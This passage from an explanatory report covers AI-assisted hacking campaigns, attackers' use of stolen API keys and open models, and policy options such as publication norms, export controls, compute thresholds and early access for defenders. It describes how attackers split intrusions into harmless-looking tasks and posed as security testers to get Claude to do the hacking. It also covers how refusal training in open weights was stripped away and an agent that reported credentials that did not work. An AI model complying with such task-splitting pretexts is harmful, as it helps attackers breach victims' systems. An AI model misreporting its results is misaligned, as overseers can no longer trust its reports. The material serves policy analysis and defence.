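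The attackers wrote software that used Claude Code and divided an attack into small tasks. Separate copies of Claude searched for weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data. The attackers told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences, and each task looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from searching to attacking. In one example sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human for two to ten minutes.

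Most of the hacking tools were standard open-source programs, and the attackers put their own engineering into connecting them to Claude. The agent sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a discovery, so people had to check its results. Better training might have reduced these errors, but the group evidently found the agent useful as it was.

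*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. The share that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain some of the increase.

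Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 but used 30 hacking techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the software around the model, which let the model carry out many stages of an attack in sequence. Anthropic devised the score, which partly measures how much Claude helped, so it can't show that skill no longer matters. But it suggests that RAND's levels are a better guide to who could train a model than to who could do damage with a rented one.

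Anthropic's September 2026 report covers individual cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious hacking with its more capable Fable and Mythos models. The table lists five of the groups, using Anthropic's labels.

| Group | Anthropic's description | What it added to the model | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
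| GTG-20006 | Espionage linked to the Russian state | Automated phishing and malware rebuilding | More than 20 organisations targeted; mail records taken from at least eight |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminal collective | Stolen AI access keys and a search for passwords in 1.8 million apps | In one theft, data from about 200 customers of a software company |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking espionage group, including two students | Swarms of agents and the flaw-finding laboratory | About 50 organisations targeted |
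| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking criminal actor | Stolen AI access keys and public hacking-agent software | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking activist | Stolen AI access keys, a custom scanner and public hacking-agent software | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets |

As far as Anthropic's accounts show, neither these five groups nor GTG-1002 trained an agent by reinforcement learning. They used a model that someone else had trained and put their effort into software, stolen passwords and access. The report does describe Z.ai collecting material to train a model in hacking skills, but Z.ai is a commercial developer.

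GTG-50020 wanted a better model and apparently tried to steal access to one instead of making one. It tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released, and all of them failed. The activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, and a ShinyHunters affiliate used a victim's key for about three weeks. Stolen keys cost the attacker almost nothing, and their use is logged under the owner's account, so an attacker who can get them has even less reason to pay for training.

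Published software did help some of these attackers. GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 both used public frameworks such as PentAGI, which connect a model to hacking tools and automate the steps of an attack. This is evidence that attackers adopt open agent software when it is ready to run. They may not adopt training recipes as readily, because a recipe takes far more work before it is useful.

Other companies' findings mostly fit this picture. Saxe cites Google, which documented models writing one-off scripts during attacks, and CrowdStrike, which documented models helping to write malware and the systems that control it. In July 2026, Microsoft described how GTG-20006 infected hotel guests' devices. Anthropic found a political influence campaign in Kenya after OpenAI tipped it off about an operator who kept returning to OpenAI's platform, which shows that a ban by one provider may only send an attacker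 to another.

Attackers are becoming more interested in open models. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios in June 2026 that people on Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's safeguards. He also said that much of the AI-written malware found in real attacks wasn't very good, and that attackers' skill hadn't caught up with their ambitions. The forum discussions show that criminals want to use these models, but they don't show that criminals have trained one.

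### How much the absence of a case proves

Zhuo and colleagues expect some attackers to have the expertise to train their own agents, but the attacker they model in detail is short of skilled labour and motivated by profit. Such an attacker would probably avoid a training project that took months of expert work, unless it saved even more labour than it took. The known cases are consistent with this, but they would look much the same if a few capable groups were training agents in private.

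Anthropic notes that it sees only what people do with Claude. An attacker who runs an open model on private hardware leaves no logs with any model provider. Investigators may find traces on the victim's machines, such as commands, files and network connections, but they can rarely tell which model produced them. It would be even harder to tell whether someone had trained that model by reinforcement learning, fine-tuned it on examples or just given it good instructions. Clear proof would probably require a seized server, a defector or a copy of the agent left on a victim's network.

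A simple calculation shows how little the silence means if detection is rare. Suppose n groups have trained hacking agents and each has an independent chance d of appearing in a public report. The chance that none appears is

P(no report) = (1 − d)ⁿ

If there are 20 groups and each has a 5% chance of detection, the probability of detecting none of them is about 36%, so hearing nothing would be only weak evidence against there being 20. If each had a 50% chance of detection, that probability would be about one in a million, and the silence would be close to proof. The true chance of detection, d, is unknown, but for a careful group that uses no outside provider it is probably much nearer to 5% than to 50%.

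Anthropic's September report may also be too early to show attacks by groups that train open models. It covers activity only up to August, and Saxe says the first open model that could reliably carry out long hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, appeared in June 2026. A group that started training on it immediately might not have finished by August, and its first attacks could take months to investigate.

The absence of such cases from these accounts is still some evidence that not many attackers were training agents with Claude's help by mid-2026. Anthropic chose its September cases because they were notable or new, so an attacker who trained an agent would have been an obvious one to include. Such an attacker would also be tempted to use a closed coding model to write the training code, as Alibaba allegedly did for its environments, and that work would leave logs. The absence is much weaker evidence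 about contractors and state agencies with their own engineers, which have the most to gain from a recipe and are best able to hide its use.

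## Rules and norms that could slow the spread

Laws and norms can't easily target training that nobody sees, so they mostly have to control the know-how, model weights and GPUs an attacker needs, or make the attacker's targets harder to break into.

### Publishing less, or later

US and EU law mostly leave researchers and their employers to decide whether to publish a method for training hacking agents. Any restraint comes from publication norms, which are shared expectations about what to publish, when and to whom.

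In computer security, under the norm of coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and waits, commonly for 90 days, before publishing the details. This works because the maker can fix the flaw in the meantime. A training recipe has no comparable flaw to fix, and the flaws in collections such as ExploitBench already have fixes, so delaying a recipe only postpones its use. The benefit depends on how long others would take to work out the recipe themselves and on what defenders do with the time.

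The delay gained by withholding a model can be short. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and it did not release the model until November. By August, two master's students at Brown University had published their own version, which they said took about $50,000 of cloud computing.

If researchers withhold part of a training recipe, the algorithm is a poor choice. Yue and colleagues found almost no difference between six training algorithms, and the open frameworks already include several. Environments and verifiers are much harder to rebuild, so a team could share them only with vetted researchers who agree not to pass them on. It could also withhold the trajectories of its strongest models, as Lee and Brumley withheld those of Claude Mythos Preview.

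The main objection to a norm of restraint in publishing is that it achieves little unless nearly everyone follows it, since another team can publish something equivalent. The norm also makes results harder to check while it lasts, and commercial suppliers such as Bugcrowd would keep selling training environments. A rule requiring these suppliers to check their customers might be easier to enforce than a norm among academics, because suppliers already sign a contract with each buyer.

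### The argument for teaching agents to hack

Zhuo and colleagues argue in their position paper that defenders should build offensive agents instead of avoiding them. They reason that working out an attack used to take weeks or months of expensive expert labour, so attackers concentrated on widely used software and left obscure systems alone. Cheap agents make the obscure systems worth attacking too.

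They then go through the usual safeguards and find a way round each:

- Developers can filter attack code out of training data, but a model that reasons well about programs can work out an attack it has never seen, or look up what it lacks.
- They can train a model to refuse, but an attack may consist of many steps that each look harmless, and further training can undo the refusals.
- They can screen a model's outputs, but someone who runs their own copy can leave the screening out.
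- They can restrict access, but weights leak, and other developers build equivalent models.

Since none of these measures stops an attacker who controls the model, Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders need agents that can show them in advance what such an attacker would find. They also argue that unreliability would not necessarily keep criminals from using agents. Phishing kits and exploit frameworks were unreliable at first, and criminals adopted them anyway because they were cheap.

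Despite its title, the paper proposes limiting who can use these agents. Developers would test each version and assign it to a release tier based on its measured ability. The strongest versions would run only in audited cyber ranges, which are isolated copies of real systems with logs that nobody can secretly alter. Developers would then turn the agents' discoveries into patches, tests and training material for defensive agents, and could release those. The plan is stricter than the open release of CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero, two projects that Zhuo also led, but those projects trained fairly weak agents that might have qualified for an open tier.

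Both sides accept some restriction and disagree mainly about whether to build the agents at all. The paper's plan depends on separating defensive skill from offensive skill, which looks difficult because training GLM-5.3 to find flaws also made it better at exploiting them. Even a released agent that is good only at detecting and explaining flaws could be an excellent starting point for training an attacking agent. The plan is more convincing for an organisation that keeps the agent private and uses it to attack copies of its own systems.

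Some known attackers used ready-made public agent software and apparently did no training of their own, which also weakens the claim that restraint is futile. Keeping finished attack agents off public websites might therefore stop more people than Zhuo and colleagues suggest, even if it wouldn't stop a capable state.

### Why US export controls don't cover published work

US export rules restrict sending certain goods, software and technical information abroad, or sharing them with foreign nationals inside the country. The rules don't apply to information or software published without limits on further distribution. They also don't apply to the results of fundamental research, meaning research that scientists ordinarily share widely and are free to publish. So a paper on a public website and its code are usually outside the rules, whoever downloads them.

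The government kept this principle when it tried to control model weights. Its January 2025 rule covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations but exempted published weights. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

The export-control exclusion for published work gives teams an awkward incentive to release attack environments to everyone. A team that shares them only with vetted researchers hasn't published them in the legal sense, so it may have to check whether it needs an export licence. Often it won't need one, but a team that posts the same files publicly doesn't have to check.

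Narrowing the exclusion would be hard. In 2015, the Commerce Department proposed export controls on certain hacking tools, and security researchers objected that the proposal would hinder ordinary reporting of flaws. The version that took effect in 2022 makes exceptions for that work. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, so a ban on publishing training software would probably face a constitutional challenge. Even if the ban survived, researchers in other countries could publish.

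On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered people inside the United States and even the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. The government was apparently concerned about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for hacking, but Anthropic considered the problem narrow. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known US use of export controls against a particular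 frontier model.

Z.ai gave its subscribers GLM-5.2 the next day. On 16 June it published the weights under the permissive MIT licence (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). The timing was probably a coincidence, because a model of that size takes months to build. But an order to an American company could not restrict a free Chinese model. Axios cites evaluations by the companies Graphistry and Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws.

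GLM-5.2 was still a poor substitute for Mythos 5, which completed about six times as many ExploitGym tasks in two hours. The order therefore kept a real capability from foreign users, but it also took it away from American defenders. The suspension doesn't seem to have lasted, since Baptista and Chen of Reuters wrote in mid-August that Anthropic was offering Mythos to vetted organisations.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

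The developer of an open-weight model can act only before it releases the weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it gave selected security partners access in controlled settings and held back the weights for about two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for such a delay before.

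Z.ai described three protections: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to refuse malicious tasks. Z.ai can apply the first two on its own servers, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Only the refusal training comes with the weights. Kumari reports that several developers published altered versions of the model within days, and that Anthropic's researchers could remove nearly all of its refusals with little effect on its general scientific ability. Z.ai had acknowledged that it couldn't control how people would use or modify the released weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

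The GLM-5.3 weights appeared on 25 August according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, or on 28 August according to *GLM-5.3* by the German site KIberblick. By 2 September, noze had counted 94,403 downloads of the full model and 441,348 of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash.

A delay can still help if the developer is prepared to cancel the release, or if defenders use the time well. Z.ai announced an approximate release date at the start, and the press accounts mention no test result that would have led it to withhold the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary hold with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. The two-week delay was also short compared with GLM-5.3's lag of roughly four months behind the best American models.

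The licence does even less to stop attackers, since a criminal would ignore its terms. GLM-5.2 came under the MIT licence, but GLM-5.3 has its own, quoted in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026). A company must pass Z.ai's security review before using the model commercially if it sells access to hosted models and if it and its affiliates have more than $10 billion in revenue over any twelve months. Z.ai decides what the review covers, so in principle it could ask a large cloud company to check its customers or monitor them for hacking. The clause doesn't apply to smaller hosts or to anyone who runs the model privately, and GLM-5.3-Flash comes under the ordinary MIT licence.

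Brand and Lambert see the change as part of a commercial trend. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires an agreement from companies that sell access to the model or sell fine-tuning of it, and MiniMax asks for one above a revenue threshold. But Google and Meta have moved to a more permissive licence. Z.ai may have added its clause as much because of competition with large cloud companies as for security.

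### Making weights safer before release

A developer could go further and test what others might turn its model into, as OpenAI did by training gpt-oss for hacking. Such a test doesn't change the original model, but it can help the developer decide whether to release it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, EU law requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to carry out adversarial testing, even if the models are open. The law presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate models trained with fewer.

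GLM-5.3 may be close to that line. A standard estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 use 40 billion of their parameters for each token. If they were pretrained on 28.5 trillion tokens, as GLM-5 was, pretraining took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. Later training adds to this, but Z.ai hasn't published enough to tell whether the total exceeds 10²⁵.

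The result of a worst-case test also depends on how good the tester's training tasks are. Someone who had tested GLM-5.2 with a few hundred puzzles before its release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, might well have missed what it could become two months later.

Filtering the pretraining data tackles the problem earlier. If the base model never learns a skill's basic components, reinforcement learning has nothing to strengthen, as may have happened with PrivEsc-LLM and Docker. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. Filtering caused no visible loss of unrelated abilities, and the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text. However, they could still use dangerous information included in the prompt.

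Hacking is harder to filter out of training data. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses without making the model much worse at everyday work, but most of the knowledge needed to attack Docker is also needed to use it. Filtering out working attack code might make it harder to train a model to hack, but an outsider could add public examples back.

A third approach is tamper resistance, which means training a model so that later training can't easily restore a dangerous skill. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined two published methods and found that small changes to the attack could defeat them. Attackers have a lasting advantage because they can keep trying on a private copy, while the developer can't update a model people have already downloaded. No published method has been shown to protect a large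 coding model against a well-funded team. Neither EU nor US law specifically requires filtering or tamper resistance, although a developer might adopt them to meet broader duties.

### The EU's one-third rule

EU law can also treat people who retrain someone else's model as the legal provider of the modified version, under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is more than one-third of the compute used to train the original model.

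A modifier who crosses that line has to document the changes, summarise the new training data and have a copyright policy for it. If the model is a systemic-risk model, the modifier also takes on the full safety duties, including notifying the Commission. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

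A run like PrivEsc-LLM comes nowhere near the line. Its base, Qwen3 4B, has about 4 billion parameters, and Alibaba says it pretrained the Qwen3 family on 36 trillion tokens. The formula above gives

6 × 4×10⁹ × 36×10¹² ≈ 8.6×10²³ operations

and one-third of that is about 2.9×10²³. The final training of PrivEsc-LLM took about 53 GPU-hours. Assume a GPU with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly that of an H100, working at 40% of its peak on average:

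53 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 7.6×10¹⁹ operations

The run used about 1/3,800 of what the rule allows. At full speed throughout, which no real run achieves, it would have used about 1/1,500 of the limit, and all four of the team's full reinforcement learning runs together would have used less than 1/300.

| Rule | Threshold in operations | How far below it the run falls |
|---|---|---|
| EU, one-third of Qwen3 4B's estimated compute | 2.9×10²³ | 3,800 times |
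| EU fallback when the original compute is unknown | 3.3×10²² | 440 times |
| EU fallback for models with systemic risk | 3.3×10²⁴ | 44,000 times |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 1.3 million times |

The two fallback figures come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

A large outside project can get much closer to the threshold. INTELLECT-3, built on GLM-4.5-Air-Base, used about 740,000 GPU-hours. If the base model has 12 billion active parameters and was trained on about 22 trillion tokens, one-third of its training compute is roughly 5.3×10²³ operations. Prime Intellect would have exceeded that threshold if its GPUs averaged more than about 20% of peak speed and all its trial runs counted. The rule could therefore impose duties for an openly documented general model but not for a small agent trained specifically to break into computers.

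The Commission deliberately chose a high threshold to spare the vast majority of developers who build on existing models, according to its *General FAQ*. A threshold low enough to include PrivEsc-LLM would also cover many companies that spend a hundred dollars adapting a model for customer service. A test based on hacking ability, like the tiers Zhuo and colleagues propose, would fit the risk better, but somebody would have to run it on every candidate model.

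Even a much lower threshold would not cover an attacker who keeps the model private, because a provider's duties apply only if it places a model on the EU market. The rule also treats the original developer differently. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that under the guidelines, later training by the original provider never creates a new model. GLM-5.3 therefore appears to count as the same model as GLM-5.2, despite its much greater hacking ability. This doesn't free Z.ai from responsibility, because a provider's duties cover the model's whole life cycle.

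### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major changes that a developer makes to an earlier model. The law defines a frontier developer by the compute that the person has used or intends to use, so someone who makes a small change to another company's model doesn't have to count that company's compute. Many of the law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

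New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have covered some models distilled from a frontier model, if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. But it applied only to developers that had already spent over $100 million training frontier models, so it wouldn't have covered a small team either. Later amendments moved the act closer to California's law.

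Neither law was written to address cheap retraining. By the estimate above, even GLM-5.3 would not meet California's definition unless its later training used more than ten times as much compute as its pretraining.

### Chips and cloud customers

Since October 2022, the United States has required licences to export the most capable AI chips to China, though it has changed the terms several times. In January 2025 it put Z.ai on a list of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Z.ai still released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The restrictions may have slowed the company, but they didn't prevent it from building the strongest open hacking model of its time. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the model card includes instructions for running the model on Huawei's Ascend chips, which reduces users' dependence on American hardware.

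Chip export controls barely affect small training runs. PrivEsc-LLM used 53 GPU-hours, which is one GPU running for a little over two days. An attacker can rent a GPU for that long or borrow one from a university. Export rules can't remove the GPUs that people already own, and an attacker in the United States doesn't need to import one.

Cloud companies could check who rents their machines. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large training runs by them, but it hadn't put the rule into force by the end of 2025. A reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations would be far too high for this problem. At 40% of peak speed, reaching it would take about 70 million GPU-hours and cost $140 million to $210 million at the rental prices used earlier. Lowering the threshold to PrivEsc-LLM's level would mean reporting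 every customer who spends at least $121.

Customer checks by cloud companies could work better against the middle band of attackers. Training every parameter of a model like GLM-5.2 takes at least 85 H200s, and a cloud company would notice an unfamiliar customer who asked for that many. The company could ask what the cluster is for and refuse customers with false identities.

A provider would still struggle to recognise a dangerous customer, because training an agent to attack software uses the same frameworks as training one to repair it, and providers usually don't inspect their customers' work. A group could also split up the job by renting GPUs from several cloud companies to generate the agent's attempts. Identity checks would therefore deter a spyware firm without its own cluster more than a state that has one.

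### Giving defenders a head start

The remaining option is to assume that capable agents will spread and to fix the software first. Developers can give defenders early access to a strong model, as Anthropic does for selected organisations through Project Glasswing. Kumari reports that participants using Claude Mythos Preview identified more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai announced a similar programme, Open Source Shield, which audits selected open-source projects and gives their maintainers access to Z.ai's models. According to Axios, the company says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Both totals come from companies promoting their own models.

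Early access works best if defenders already have it when an attack begins. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, safeguards on American frontier models blocked their use in the investigation, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2. An AI developer that registers defenders in advance can switch off some of those safeguards for them.

Finding a flaw protects nobody until the users have installed a fix. Suppose developers release a fix on the first day of a head start, and that half of the remaining vulnerable machines receive it in every period of length h. After a head start of L days, the share still vulnerable is

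2^(−L/h)

| Time for half of the machines to update | Still vulnerable after two weeks | Still vulnerable after four months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days, such as a browser that updates itself | 25% | Almost none |
| 30 days | 72% | 6% |
| 180 days, such as neglected office equipment | 95% | 63% |

These update times are invented for illustration. If they were accurate, a delay like Z.ai's would mainly protect software that updates itself, and even a four-month lead would leave most neglected equipment exposed. The calculation also understates the exposure because it assumes that the fix is ready at once. Volunteers maintain much of the affected software, and if each of Glasswing's 10,000 flaws took one working day to confirm, repair and test, the work would occupy about 45 people for a year.

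A published fix can also help attackers, since it shows where the flaw was. GLM-5.3-Flash built its $20.40 browser attack from public information about known flaws. An organisation that installs updates once a month would be vulnerable to such an attack for weeks.

Early access is voluntary, but governments have begun to regulate patching. CISA sets US federal agencies deadlines for fixing flaws it knows attackers are using. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most connected products to handle vulnerabilities and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. Factories and hospitals may still not install those updates, and many machines stay in use long after their makers stop supporting them.
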